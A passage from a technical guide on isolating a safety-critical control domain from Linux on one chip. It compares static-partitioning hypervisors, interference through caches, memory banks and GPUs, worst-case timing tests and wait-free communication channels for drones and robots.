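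Devices also send interrupts, signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a handler. All the cores share the part of the interrupt controller that stores each interrupt's priority and destination. If Linux could write to this part freely, it could switch off the timer that starts the safety monitor. The hypervisor therefore traps Linux's writes and carries out only those that concern Linux's own interrupts.

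On many Arm chips the hypervisor also has to receive each device interrupt and pass it on. Martins and Pinto measured the resulting delay on the same board that the tracking drone uses. An interrupt took about 0.2 microseconds to reach a program running without a hypervisor, 0.8 with Bao, 1.1 with Jailhouse, 2.8 with Xen and 9.4 with seL4. On a chip with little other load, even the longest of these delays is less than 0.5% of the pendulum monitor's 2 ms period.

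The order of delivery could matter more. When 16 interrupts arrived close together, only Xen and Bao delivered them by priority. Jailhouse and seL4's virtual-machine software delivered them in order of arrival, so an unimportant interrupt could be delivered before the one that starts the control loop. Modifying Bao and Jailhouse to send interrupts straight to the virtual machine brings the delay close to what it is without a hypervisor, but the hypervisor can then hardly use interrupts itself, for example to manage a shared device.

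### Shared clocks, resets and power

A device that Linux cannot access can still depend on something that Linux controls. Every device needs a clock signal, power and a connection to the chip's pins, and most can be reset. The controls for these are often in one block for the whole chip. Martins and Pinto point out that the hypervisor cannot divide these controls securely if their registers share a page, or if a separate management processor operates them without distinguishing between virtual machines.

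The separation can fail even without an attacker. To save power, Linux normally switches off hardware clocks that none of its drivers has claimed. If the motor controller belongs to the safe domain, Linux has no driver for it and may stop its clock during start-up. The safe domain's memory would then remain intact, but its commands would no longer drive the motors.

Programmable logic raises the same problem. The pendulum's angle sensors depend on a circuit there, and a Linux system with permission to load new circuits could erase it.

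The hypervisor can intercept requests to these controls, including calls to the firmware, and pass on only the permitted ones. Martins and Pinto recommend this, either by emulating the control registers or through a standard interface, but note that it adds drivers to the hypervisor, which enlarges the trusted base. They would prefer chip makers to provide separate controls for each partition. Until chip makers do, engineers have to trace the clock, reset, power and pins of every safety-critical device by hand.

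### Fixed partitions and dynamic sharing

A general-purpose hypervisor such as KVM shares hardware dynamically. It can run more virtual processors than the chip has cores, switch between them, and create or remove virtual machines while others run. This uses the hardware efficiently, but the code that moves resources between virtual machines stays active and reachable throughout operation.

Static partitioning needs little hypervisor code because it fixes the division of hardware at start-up. Each virtual processor has a physical core to itself, so the hypervisor needs no scheduler. *Static Hardware Partitioning on RISC-V* (2022) describes the goal of Jailhouse as a hypervisor that does nothing once every partition is running. In practice, Arm's interrupt hardware often requires the hypervisor to intervene after that point.

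This separation leaves some hardware idle. When the pendulum's safe domain has finished its work for a 2 ms cycle, Linux cannot use that domain's core. The separation is usually still worthwhile for a machine that can hurt people, because the designers can list in advance everything Linux will ever be able to access.

Some hypervisors keep a privileged virtual machine that can start and stop the others, which weakens the "static" label. In Jailhouse, this is the Linux system that loaded the hypervisor, and Martins and Pinto argue that it belongs in the trusted base of every other virtual machine. If the neural networks run on that same Linux system, an attacker may be able to stop the safe domain without touching its memory. Xen traditionally has a similar privileged domain, Dom0, but can now start all its virtual machines directly. On Xen, the safe domain should be one that no other domain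 can control or monitor. ELISA Project's *The Final Phase of Xen Safety* (2026) reports a talk by Stefano Stabellini of AMD that describes such domains.

Running Linux on the same chip also delays start-up. With Bao, a small FreeRTOS system was ready after 1.7 seconds on its own but after 5.7 seconds when Linux started alongside it. Martins and Pinto trace most of the start-up time to the bootloader, which copies the large Linux image into memory before the hypervisor runs. With Jailhouse, where Linux has to boot first, FreeRTOS took 6.2 seconds. A drone can wait that long on the ground but not after a reset of the whole chip in flight.

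### Seven hypervisors compared

Martins and Pinto counted the source lines of four open-source hypervisors configured for static partitioning. Fewer lines mean less code to certify. The table has no figures for commercial hypervisors, which Martins and Pinto left out partly because of licensing.

| Hypervisor | Source lines | Main assurance evidence | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | – | Prototypes and experiments by the Pisa group | Commercial |
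| Jailhouse | 12,100, including its Linux driver | Small size, published tests | GPLv2 |
| Bao | 8,400 | Small size, published tests | Apache 2.0 |
| Xen | 67,300 | Certification work in progress | GPLv2 |
| PikeOS | – | Safety and security certificates | Commercial |
| XtratuM | – | Support for ARINC 653, the avionics partitioning standard | Commercial in current versions |
| seL4 | 14,800, plus 40,200 for its virtual-machine software | Machine-checked proofs | GPLv2 |

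PikeOS has the clearest certification record. Its vendor, SYSGO, lists version 5.1.3 as pre-certified by the testing company TÜV SÜD to the highest levels of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 (ASIL D) and the avionics standard DO-178C (DAL A), and to SIL 3 of the industrial standard IEC 61508. Pre-certification lets a manufacturer reuse the vendor's evidence, but the finished machine still needs its own assessment. For security, Germany's federal office for information security, BSI (2022), certified the same version at level EAL 5, with several stricter requirements added. Both sets of certificates are specific to that version, so a team using a different one has to check what still applies.

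The Xen Project's *Open virtualization for safety-conscious systems* states that Xen is not certified and that certification depends on the complete system. AMD is leading an effort to make Xen certifiable to ASIL D and SIL 3. By May 2026, assessors had approved the safety concept, and the team was close to finishing the next phase, carrying out the approved plans. A talk listed for Open Source Summit Europe (2026) in October still described the work as ongoing. *The Xen Project is Serious About Safety, So It Formed a Committee* (Rudra, 2026) reported that the project also formed a safety committee in August. AMD, EPAM and Renesas contributed the committee's initial documents and tests.

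Test coverage is one of the main obstacles. The tests have to exercise every path in the certified program, but Xen contains code for processors and uses that a given product will never need. The team therefore changes the source so that the compiler can recognise and delete unreachable code. Because assessors judge the program that ships, Xen's line count is less of a handicap than it looks.

Jailhouse and Bao have far less code to assess but also less documentation. In 2023, Martins and Pinto found that none of the four open-source projects supplied all the documents that certification needs, such as requirements specifications, and that Xen was the first to start producing them. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) takes Jailhouse as uncertified and considers how to assess it for cars. Bao or Jailhouse is a reasonable choice for a research drone. PikeOS makes certification much easier for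 a manufacturer that needs it soon, but makes the manufacturer dependent on one vendor.

### Separation kernels and the seL4 proofs

John Rushby proposed judging such software by proof when he introduced the separation kernel in 1981. He wanted a small kernel that makes one computer behave like several separate machines joined by known communication lines. Its developers would have to prove that information cannot flow between the partitions in any other way. This standard is demanding because partitions on one computer can share caches and a power supply, while separate machines do not. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 but withdrew them in 2011, on the grounds that meeting them did not give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel.

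The kernel with the most extensive proofs is seL4. Heiser (2026), one of its creators, reports in *seL4* that the first proof took 11 person-years and covered 8,500 lines of C code. It established functional correctness, meaning the code behaves exactly as specified. Later proofs showed that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (it cannot read data without permission). The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was finished in 2026.

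seL4 also limits the damage from its larger, unproved parts. Each virtual machine has its own management software, which runs without kernel privileges. A bug in Linux's copy can harm Linux but not the safe domain. Martins and Pinto consider this much better for security than the other three designs, even though seL4 has more code than Jailhouse or Bao and passes on interrupts more slowly than all three.

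The proofs depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- The hardware works as its specification describes.
- About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations correctly.
- Devices that use DMA are absent or behave properly.
- Confidentiality covers only the channels in the hardware model, which leaves out leaks through timing.

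The assumption about DMA is serious for this design because cameras and neural accelerators rely on DMA. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration includes the SMMU. Heiser also notes that the verification applies only to a single core, but the pendulum and the drone run Linux on three cores and the safe domain on a fourth. A team that put seL4 on such a board would benefit from a carefully built kernel but could not claim that the proofs cover its configuration.

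Two seL4 releases support that caution. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a bug that let a program crash the kernel when it ran virtual machines on several Arm cores, a configuration the proofs do not cover. Version 17.0.0, released in 2026, fixed further problems in unverified code, several of which Anthropic reported. These bugs do not contradict the proofs, but they show that a configuration similar to a verified one can still fail.

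### Security monitoring from the hypervisor

CLARE, the hypervisor used in the pendulum and the rover, includes an intrusion monitor like the one in the Pisa group's 2020 proposal. The monitor works from outside the virtual machine, so malicious software inside cannot switch it off. If it detects abnormal execution, CLARE can shut down the virtual machine and restore a trusted copy. Nesti and colleagues also list control-flow checks, which catch illegitimate jumps, and random placement of programs in memory, which makes the programs harder to exploit.

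They treat these features as a supplement and do not evaluate them. A restored copy still has the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attack may happen again. The monitoring also cannot detect a bad command produced by normal execution, such as the approach flight caused by the patterned umbrella. The safe domain must be able to control the machine while Linux restarts, however often that happens.

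### Configuration checklist

1. List every physical memory range. Confirm that the hypervisor's table for Linux contains no private memory of the safe domain and no memory of the hypervisor itself.
2. List everything on the chip that can start a memory transfer, including secondary cores and circuits in programmable logic. Name the unit that restricts each one, and disable any that has none.
3. Turn on the SMMU before any untrusted software starts, and have it block every device that the configuration does not list.
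4. Keep Linux and the secondary cores away from the registers that control the SMMU, the protection units and the safe domain's DMA engines.
5. Check that no memory page contains registers of devices from both domains.
6. Give each interrupt to one domain, and test the order of delivery when many arrive at once.
7. Trace the clock, reset, power and pins of every device in the safe domain. Confirm that Linux cannot change them, directly or through firmware, and cannot reload programmable logic that the safe domain uses.
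8. Remove the rich domain's ability to stop, restart or reconfigure the safe domain.
9. Decide what the hypervisor does after a refused access, and confirm that the safe domain keeps running when it happens.
10. Record the exact versions and settings of the hypervisor and firmware, and compare them with those that any certificate or proof covers.
11. On the finished board, attempt forbidden writes from the Linux kernel, from each DMA device and from each secondary core.

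## Limiting how much one domain can slow the other

An attacker on Linux who cannot overwrite the monitor's memory can still read and write Linux's own memory as fast as the hardware allows. Running an ordinary neural network can produce the same traffic without an attack. If this traffic delays the safe domain enough, the flight controller misses its cycle and the drone becomes unstable, even though no forbidden access occurred.

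A monitor that needs 1 ms in every 4 ms when the rest of the chip is idle uses 25% of its core. If interference makes it 2.25 times slower, it needs 56%, which may still be acceptable. If interference makes it more than four times slower, it can't finish in time even with the core to itself. Published tests on embedded chips include slowdowns of both sizes.

### From the core to a memory bank

On the Zynq UltraScale+, each main core has a private 32 KB data cache, and all four cores share a 1 MB second-level cache. A read from the safe domain's core can be delayed in four places:

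1. **The shared cache.** When Linux loads data, the cache may discard some of the safe domain's data to make room. The safe domain then has to fetch it from main memory again.
2. **The interconnect.** This carries requests from the cores, the camera interface and the accelerators to memory.
3. **The memory controller.** It queues the requests and reorders them to raise total throughput, so an urgent request may wait behind others.
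4. **The memory bank.** A memory chip contains several banks, each a grid of rows. A bank has to open a row before anything can read or write it, and can have only one row open at a time.

A program whose data fits in the private cache rarely uses the shared cache. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, found almost no slowdown for vision programs that seldom needed the shared cache. This is a practical reason to keep the monitor and the fallback controller small.

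Programs that need more memory do much worse. *SP-IMPact* (Costa, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) ran test programs in a Linux virtual machine under the Bao hypervisor on the drone's board, while a second virtual machine used the other three cores to read or write continuously. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) tested two Raspberry Pi models, a Jetson AGX Orin and an Intel desktop. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) ran robot software on the processor cores of an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and GPU share one memory, while a language model ran on the GPU. The table also includes two results from Pradhan and colleagues.

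| Platform | Program under test | Load on the rest of the chip | Running time compared with running alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 (the drone's board) | Image-corner detection | Three cores writing to a 1 MB buffer | 2.25 times |
| Rockchip RK3568 | Feature tracking, 640 × 480 images | One core writing | Up to 1.59 times |
| Rockchip RK3588 | The same | One core loading data into the cache ahead of use | Up to 1.10 times |
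| Raspberry Pi 5 | Sequential reads of a large array | Three cores writing to one memory bank | 88 times |
| DGX Spark | Obstacle maps, stereo matching and two search tasks | Language model on the GPU | 1.7 to 2.5 times |

The Raspberry Pi result is an extreme case, because the program under test does little except read memory. But the three hostile cores caused it by writing less than 440 MB/s in total, under 3% of the board's peak memory bandwidth. When the same cores read from all the banks, they slowed the program much less, even though they used much more bandwidth.

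Sullivan and colleagues explain this with an example. A program sends one request to each of eight banks and needs all eight answers before it can continue. If an attacker also sends one request to each bank, every request waits for at most one other. If the attacker instead sends all eight to the same bank, one of the program's requests may wait for eight others, which delays the whole program.

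### Dividing the cache by colour

Cache colouring stops the domains from displacing each other's data in the shared cache. It needs no special hardware, because the hypervisor already decides which physical memory pages each domain receives.

In a 16-way cache, each address can go in any of 16 slots, and part of the address determines which group of 16. The calculation for the Zynq chip's shared cache, with memory pages of 4 KB, is:

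- Size of one way: 1 MB / 16 = 64 KB
- Number of colours: 64 KB / 4 KB = 16
- Cache space per colour: 1 MB / 16 = 64 KB
- Space reserved by four colours: 4 × 64 KB = 256 KB

Colours repeat every 16 pages. The page at 0x80000000 has colour 0, the next page at 0x80001000 has colour 1, and the page at 0x80010000 has colour 0 again. If the safe domain receives only pages of colours 0 to 3 and Linux only pages of colours 4 to 15, their data never occupies the same cache slots.

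Bao offers only eight colours on this chip, each covering 128 KB. A way of the private data cache is 8 KB, or two pages, so using all 16 colours would also split each core's private cache in half.

Colouring limits each domain to part of the cache and restricts which memory pages it can use. A domain with a quarter of the colours can use only a quarter of the pages in any memory range, and the hypervisor has to map those scattered pages one by one. In tests without any hostile load, Costa and colleagues found that corner detection took 1.45 times as long with two of the eight colours and 1.18 times as long with five. Programs that used little memory slowed by 2% at most.

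Under hostile load, using colouring to give the corner-detection program half of the cache reduced its slowdown from 2.25 to 1.80 times, removing only about a third of the added time. The rest of the delay comes from the program's smaller share of the cache and from competition for the interconnect and main memory, which colouring does not divide. Colouring can even increase that competition, because a hostile program with less cache accesses main memory more often.

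Newer Arm chips can divide their third-level cache in hardware, by reserving groups of four ways. Pradhan and colleagues compared this with colouring on the two Rockchip chips and found neither consistently better. Hardware division is easier to set up, but the hypervisor has to prevent Linux from accessing the registers that control it.

Giving a program too small a share of the cache can slow it more than leaving the cache undivided. When another core on the RK3568 wrote continuously, the feature tracker took at most 1.59 times as long with an undivided cache, 1.63 times with half of it and 2.80 times with a quarter. A likely reason is that these chips let long runs of writes bypass the third-level cache, so dividing that cache took space from the tracker without stopping the other core's writes.

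### Limiting memory traffic

Bandwidth regulation limits contention for the interconnect and main memory. MemGuard, the best-known software method, gives each core a budget of memory accesses per period. A hardware counter in the core tracks these accesses, and when the core has used its budget, the regulator stops it until the next period.

Each access normally transfers one cache line of 64 bytes. A budget of 10,000 accesses per millisecond therefore allows:

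10,000 × 64 bytes = 640,000 bytes per millisecond = 640 MB/s

This is a small fraction of what a modern memory chip can deliver, but it does not protect against the attack on a single bank. Sullivan and colleagues calculate the guaranteed bandwidth, which is what remains when every request needs a different row of the same bank. On most of their boards, a bank needs about 60 nanoseconds between one row and the next, so the guaranteed bandwidth is about 1.07 GB/s (64 bytes / 60 ns). They measured 1.04 GB/s on the Jetson AGX Orin, whose peak bandwidth is 204.8 GB/s.

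Each access takes 60 nanoseconds, so a core allowed 10,000 accesses per millisecond can occupy one bank 60% of the time. Two Linux cores, each with that budget, could keep the bank busy all the time, and the attack on the Raspberry Pi would have stayed within the budget.

Budgets that do protect the safe domain are very tight. On a simulated four-core RISC-V chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit three cores to 53 MB/s in total, or roughly 830 accesses per millisecond, to keep the slowdown on the fourth to about 10%. In their isolation test, Ottaviano and colleagues limited the main cores to about 5 MB/s, or about 78 accesses per millisecond.

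A core that has used up its budget stands idle even if nothing else needs the memory, which mostly slows the neural network's domain. Regulation also allows bursts of memory traffic. A core can use its whole budget at the start of a period, and a monitor that runs for 0.2 ms may overlap with the entire burst. Shorter periods spread the traffic more evenly but interrupt the cores more often.

Counting accesses to each bank separately would waste much less bandwidth. The hostile cores could then use 53 MB/s on every bank instead of 53 MB/s in total. In simulation, this made ordinary programs on the limited cores 5.74 times faster on average, while the protected program's worst slowdown rose only from 1.10 to 1.13 times. The circuit added less than 0.5% to the chip's area and lowered its maximum clock speed by 3%. The design is promising, but it needs new hardware, so designers can't add it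 to today's boards in software.

A hypervisor can also give the domains separate banks by choosing which pages each domain gets, much as it does with cache colours. This is easy on a Raspberry Pi 4, where three address bits select the bank. On the Jetson AGX Orin, each of the eight bits that identify a bank depends on seven to nine address bits, and Sullivan and colleagues had to work out the mapping by timing pairs of accesses.

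### Why GPU work is hard to interrupt

The safe domain in this design does not use the GPU, so it doesn't have to wait for GPU work. Poor GPU scheduling mainly makes the perception network late, which can make the monitor switch to the fallback unnecessarily. The GPU's memory traffic, however, does affect the safe domain.

A program sends work to a GPU as kernels, which are small programs that run in many parallel copies. One pass through a neural network can involve hundreds of kernels. The GPU divides each kernel into blocks and distributes the blocks among its compute units. According to *Hummingbird* (2026), most Nvidia GPUs do not let users interrupt a kernel after submitting it.

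The GPU can switch between processes, but not in a way that suits real-time work. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler on Nvidia's Jetson boards. Each process gets a time slice in turn, regardless of its Linux priority, and users cannot set the slice length. Before a switch, the GPU finishes the running blocks, saves many registers and flushes its caches. This takes 0.05 to 0.75 ms.

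Suppose the detection network needs 20 ms of GPU time, three other processes are also using the GPU, each slice lasts 2 ms and each switch takes 0.5 ms. One round of four slices and four switches takes 10 ms. The network needs ten rounds, so its 20 ms of work can take 100 ms. If another process joins, the total rises to 125 ms.

Wang and colleagues changed the driver so that the process with the highest priority gets the GPU first. Programmers mark where each program's GPU work starts and ends, and the driver holds back lower-priority processes between those marks. In the example, the network would then finish in little more than 20 ms. They also derived formulas for the longest response time, but these require the worst-case execution time of each piece of GPU work, which tests by Que and colleagues showed is difficult to establish.

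### Dividing a GPU between programs

Programs can use different parts of the GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three Nvidia mechanisms. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run together without strictly dividing the hardware. Green Contexts reserve compute units for a program, but not memory or buses. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides compute units and memory resources in hardware, and it isolated programs well on the A100, a data-centre card.

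Running kernels on separate compute units removes some of the interference between them. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) found that kernels on the same compute unit compete for its scheduler, arithmetic circuits and local memory. According to *PairSight* (2026), kernels on different units interfere mainly through the GPU's shared cache and main memory. Kernels that use a lot of memory are affected most. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts can split the eight compute units into two groups of four, but both groups still share the same path to memory.

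MIG recently became available on the Jetson Thor, a robotics computer. NVIDIA's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency* describes two partitions, with 12 and 8 compute units, and says each has its own cache and memory bandwidth. It suggests using the smaller one for control or safety-critical work but gives no measurements of worst-case delay.

The feature may also be immature. In a 2026 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a user reported that programs on the smaller partition hung at start-up if a language model was already running on the larger one. Nvidia's staff could not reproduce this, but they tested with a different program. One user's report is weak evidence, but a team planning to put safety-critical work on the smaller partition should test this case.

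Even if MIG works as described, it only separates programs from each other and does not protect them from a compromised Linux system. The setup commands in NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)* run with administrator rights on Linux, so an attacker with those rights could presumably delete the partitions.

### GPU traffic that slows the processor cores

Giving the GPU fewer compute units does little to speed up software on the processor cores. Zhang and Ma cut the language model on the DGX Spark from 48 compute units to 8, the minimum, and the robot tasks ran only slightly faster. The same model did not slow the robot tasks at all on a server whose GPU has its own memory, which suggests that the slowdown comes from the memory the DGX Spark's GPU and processor cores share. Software on the DGX Spark cannot measure or limit the GPU's share of memory bandwidth.

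Their scheduler, Ripple, works around this by using the regular structure of neural networks. A network's layers run in a fixed order, and the amount of data each layer reads is known in advance. Ripple works as follows:

1. It divides each pass through the network into groups of layers and can pause between groups.
2. For each robot task, it estimates how much GPU traffic the task can tolerate before missing its deadline.
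3. It lets the next layers run only if their traffic fits within the smallest remaining allowance.
4. When a task finishes, it uses the measured time to correct the estimate.

In tests with four mixes of robot tasks, Ripple consistently kept missed deadlines to 2% or less. The GPU also finished its time-critical image analysis on time and still made progress on the language model. No other tested method did both. For a task that runs 20 times a second, 2% is one miss every 2.5 seconds on average. That might be acceptable for an obstacle map, but a flight controller should not be exposed to it. Ripple also relies on changes to the software that runs the network. In the two-domain design this software belongs to the rich domain, so Ripple could keep perception tasks on time but could not protect the safe domain from an attacker.

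Work on neural processors, which are chips or circuits built only for neural networks, is at an earlier stage. Zhang and Ma know of one other scheduler that needs no bandwidth counters. SERENO (2026) keeps a network running in the background on a phone's neural processor from slowing the app on the screen. It handles one app and one network at a time, whereas a robot usually runs several of each.

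### FPGA accelerators

The tracking drone's accelerator follows a list of instructions that a compiler prepared in advance, so its running time varies less than a GPU's. It is also hard to interrupt, because saving its state takes a long time. But if each network runs to completion and has a known maximum running time, the designers can calculate how long the next one may have to wait.

The accelerator's steady timing benefits only part of the perception software. On the drone, the slowest steps were preparing the image and processing the network's results. Both run on Linux's cores, so interference in the shared cache or memory affects them as it does any other program.

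An FPGA accelerator can also bypass a limit on the cores' memory traffic. MemGuard counts the accesses that each core makes, but the accelerator reads the network's weights and the images directly from memory. A Linux program could therefore start the accelerator with a few instructions and cause heavy traffic without using up its core's budget.

Designers have to limit such traffic where the accelerator connects to the rest of the chip. The Zynq UltraScale+ has hardware regulators there, and Ottaviano and colleagues used them for the programmable logic and the real-time cores. Designers still need MemGuard as well, because the regulators treat the four main cores as one source of traffic, so a limit on Linux's three cores would also apply to the safe domain's core.

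### The drone's frame-rate test

The drone's builders tested how much the hypervisor slows the detection network. They first ran Linux on three cores, with and without the hypervisor, and the distributions of frame rates were almost identical. When they then removed the hypervisor and gave Linux all four cores, the average rose from 27.5 to 29.6 frames per second.

The hypervisor itself therefore had almost no effect on performance, but reserving a core for the safe domain lowered the frame rate by about 7%. The true reduction may be larger, because the camera supplies only 30 frames per second and the four-core system had nearly reached that limit.

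The test provides little evidence about protection because it measured Linux rather than the safe domain. The builders also programmed the FreeRTOS core to stay off the memory bus so that its traffic would not distort the comparison. This was a reasonable way to measure overhead, but none of their experiments measured how much a heavy load on Linux delays the flight controller.

The safe domain's tasks normally take a few hundred microseconds, and the monitor runs every 10 ms. A slowdown of 2.25 times would probably be harmless. With a slowdown of 88 times, a 0.3 ms task would take 26 ms and miss its deadline. The drone's actual slowdown is likely to be much closer to 2.25 than to 88, but someone has to measure it.

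### Measuring the worst slowdown

The following procedure combines methods from these tests. It measures execution time within the safe domain but not the delay in passing data between the domains, which needs a separate test.

1. Use the finished board with the final clock speeds, power settings, cache division and bandwidth limits. Disable automatic changes of clock speed if the product will do so too.
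2. Run the actual monitor, fallback controller and flight controller, with inputs that make them do the most work. Include the moment of switching to the fallback.
3. Measure each task's longest execution time with the rest of the chip idle.
4. Replace the software on Linux's cores with programs that access memory continuously. Test reads, full-line writes, single-byte changes and prefetches separately, because different chips are sensitive to different ones.
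5. Vary the size of the memory area from less than the private cache to more than twice the shared cache. Pradhan and colleagues went from 8 KB to 8 MB and often found the worst slowdown near the size of the shared cache, so testing only the largest area can miss it.
6. Find out which address bits select the memory bank, and have all of Linux's cores write to different rows of one bank.
7. Add the accelerator, the camera and every other device that can access memory, first one at a time and then all together. Use traffic generators in the programmable logic if the normal network does not produce the heaviest load.
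8. Repeat each test many times, starting the hostile load at different points in the safe domain's cycle. Record the longest time, not the average.
9. Divide the longest time under load by the longest time from step 3 to get the slowdown. Use the longest time itself, plus a margin, as the execution time C when checking whether all tasks meet their deadlines.
10. If they don't, tighten the bandwidth limits and test again. Repeat the whole procedure after any change to the hardware, firmware or hypervisor.

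Ottaviano and colleagues automated the search in step 10 to find limits that kept the slowdown to at most 20%. Their script started from a limit of 950 MB/s, which was too high to have any effect, and halved the search range each time. It ran each benchmark 30 times per setting and kept the worst result. Without limits, some programs had slowed by more than 350%, and a few needed limits as low as 4 MB/s on the rest of the chip.

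Thirty runs are enough to compare settings but too few to establish a worst case, because rare delays on a Jetson appeared only in a set of 100,000 runs. Even in a much longer test, the worst slowdown observed may be less than the worst possible. The margin in step 9 has to cover the difference, and the safety case has to justify the size of that margin.

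## Passing data between domains and detecting silence or lateness

A safe domain that always runs on time still depends on Linux for part of its input. On the tracking drone, Linux supplies each new setpoint, the position or heading the flight controller should aim for. Linux can send a damaged setpoint, send it late or stop sending setpoints. The safe domain has to detect each of these failures without waiting for Linux.

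### Channels that cannot block the reader

Virtual machines on one chip can exchange data over a virtual network or through shared memory. A virtual network supports standard protocols and can reach other computers, but *Towards Virtual Networking for a Time-Triggered Hypervisor* (2026) warns that delays become unpredictable when several virtual machines send at once. Shared memory has the least overhead, and both the drone and the rover use it.

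The rover has one buffer for each direction. The safe domain can write to the first and Linux can only read it, while the second has the opposite permissions. An intruder on Linux can therefore fill the second buffer with false commands but cannot change the LiDAR distances in the first. The drone has two channels from Linux to the safe domain, one for setpoints and one for signals that Linux is still running.

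On the pendulum, each channel holds a single message, and a new message overwrites the old one. This is better than a queue for control commands. If Linux stalled and then sent five setpoints at once, a monitor that took one from a queue every 10 ms would spend 40 ms on outdated setpoints before it reached the newest. Queues suit data that must not get lost, such as log entries.

Programs that share memory often take turns using a lock, which one program holds while the other waits. If Linux crashed while holding the lock, the monitor would wait forever, and an attacker could cause the same wait on purpose. Eclipse S-CORE's *Architecture Concept*, a design for open-source car software, avoids locks for this reason. The drone's channels are wait-free, so each side finishes its read or write in a limited number of steps whatever the other side does.

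A simple wait-free channel could work as follows:

1. The writer fills a slot that does not hold the newest message.
2. It then changes a single number, the index of the newest slot.
3. The reader looks up the index and copies that slot into its own memory.
4. If the copy is inconsistent because the writer changed the slot in the meantime, the reader tries once more. If that fails too, it carries on as if no new message had arrived.

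In some channels, the reader must also mark which slot it is using, so it needs write access to part of the shared memory. A faulty reader could then mark every slot and leave the sender with nowhere to put new data. In the Eclipse S-CORE design, only the sender can write to the messages themselves, and the markings of safety-rated programs are in a separate memory area from those of other programs. If a program without a safety rating blocks too many slots, the sender excludes it.

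The reader must also handle a writer that violates the protocol. According to Altera's *CLARE* (2026), a product description, the hypervisor used in the Pisa prototypes supplies only basic communication mechanisms, and additional software on each operating system implements the channels. An intruder can replace the Linux copy of that software. If a buffer has two slots and the intruder sets the index to 900, a reader that uses the index unchecked would fetch data from outside the buffer, so the safe domain must check the index first.

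### Checking each message

AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises car software, defines checks for messages between computers in its *E2E Protocol Specification*. These combine a counter, an identifier for the type of data, a checksum and a time limit. The original profiles were meant for cables between a car's computers, but the same checks are useful for shared memory, where a reader can pick up half of an old message and half of a new one. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) cautions that the specification gives little information about what share of faults the checks catch.

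On the drone, the monitor could check each setpoint in this order:

1. **Copy.** Copy the message into private memory, then check and use only the copy. Otherwise Linux could replace a value after it had passed the check.
2. **Checksum.** Recalculate the checksum, a short number computed from the bytes of the message, and reject the message if the result differs.
3. **Sequence number.** Compare the message's number with the last accepted one. The same number means that nothing new has arrived, and a lower one means that an old message has reappeared. A gap is normal in a channel that keeps only the newest message.
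4. **Timestamp.** Reject the message if its data is too old.
5. **Range.** Accept each value only if it lies between its limits. Rejecting values that are too high or too low is not equivalent, because computers can also store "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so it would pass.

The limits on age must account for how often the sender runs. The drone's tracking task on Linux runs every 34 ms and the monitor runs every 10 ms, so the monitor normally reads the same setpoint three or four times. A repeated setpoint indicates a fault only if it stays unchanged for much longer than 34 ms.

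The timestamp should record when the camera took the image, not when Linux sent the message. On the drone, preparing an image takes 25 ms on average, running the network 9 ms and processing its results 31 ms. A setpoint is therefore about 65 ms old when Linux writes it to shared memory, even if nothing has gone wrong. If an image waits in a queue for another 200 ms, a timestamp taken at sending won't include the delay.

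In the pendulum and the rover, the safe domain supplies the sensor data, so it can check whether a command is based on old measurements without relying on Linux's clock. It can number each set of measurements and require Linux to return that number with its command. An old number means the measurements were old.

Message length also needs a limit. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty found that messages of up to 128 bytes worked on the UNO Q, the board with a separate microcontroller, but a 256-byte test message left the microcontroller unable to respond to calls for a sustained period. A buffer that accepts only messages of one fixed size avoids this problem.

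These checks catch accidents and bugs, but an attacker who controls Linux can pass them all by calculating a correct checksum, incrementing the counter and choosing values within the limits. A digital signature would not help if Linux created it, because the attacker could sign with the same key.

### Where the delay comes from

The drone's builders divided the delay between Linux writing a setpoint and the monitor finishing with it into four parts:

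delay = channel latency + wait for the monitor's next run + time taken by higher-priority tasks + the monitor's own computation

- The channel latency is always below 1 microsecond.
- The wait can be anything up to 10 ms, because the monitor runs every 10 ms.
- The higher-priority tasks take up to about 0.49 ms, nearly all of it for the flight controller.
- The monitor's own computation takes about 0.35 ms.

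The receiver's period accounts for by far the largest part of the delay. In an hour of continuous operation, the setpoint delay ranged from 0.89 to 9.5 ms. The task that checks whether Linux is still running has the highest priority and runs every 4 ms. The delay on its channel ranged from 0.30 to 3.74 ms.

A faster channel would make no practical difference. *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 us Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation* (2025) measured round trips of 200 to 300 nanoseconds through shared memory between an isolated core and the cores running Linux. Even a channel with no latency would shorten the drone's longest setpoint delay by only about 0.01%. Eclipse S-CORE's *Inter-process Communication* notes that communication software cannot control the delay if the receiving program is not running when the data arrives.

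Running the drone's monitor every 4 ms would reduce the longest wait from 10 ms to 4 ms. The monitor would then use about 9% of its core instead of 3.5%, but the core has room for this because its tasks currently use about 16% in total. The benefit would be modest, though, because the image processing before the channel takes about 65 ms.

Reading the channel at fixed times keeps the safe domain's workload predictable. Linux could instead send an interrupt to start the monitor whenever a setpoint is ready. This would remove most of the wait for the next read, but an attacker on Linux could then interrupt the safe domain as often as the hardware allowed.

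The published timings measure different things:

| Measurement | Result | Period of the receiving task |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: setpoint from Linux to the monitor | 0.89 to 9.5 ms | 10 ms |
| Drone: sign of life from Linux to the checking task | 0.30 to 3.74 ms | 4 ms |
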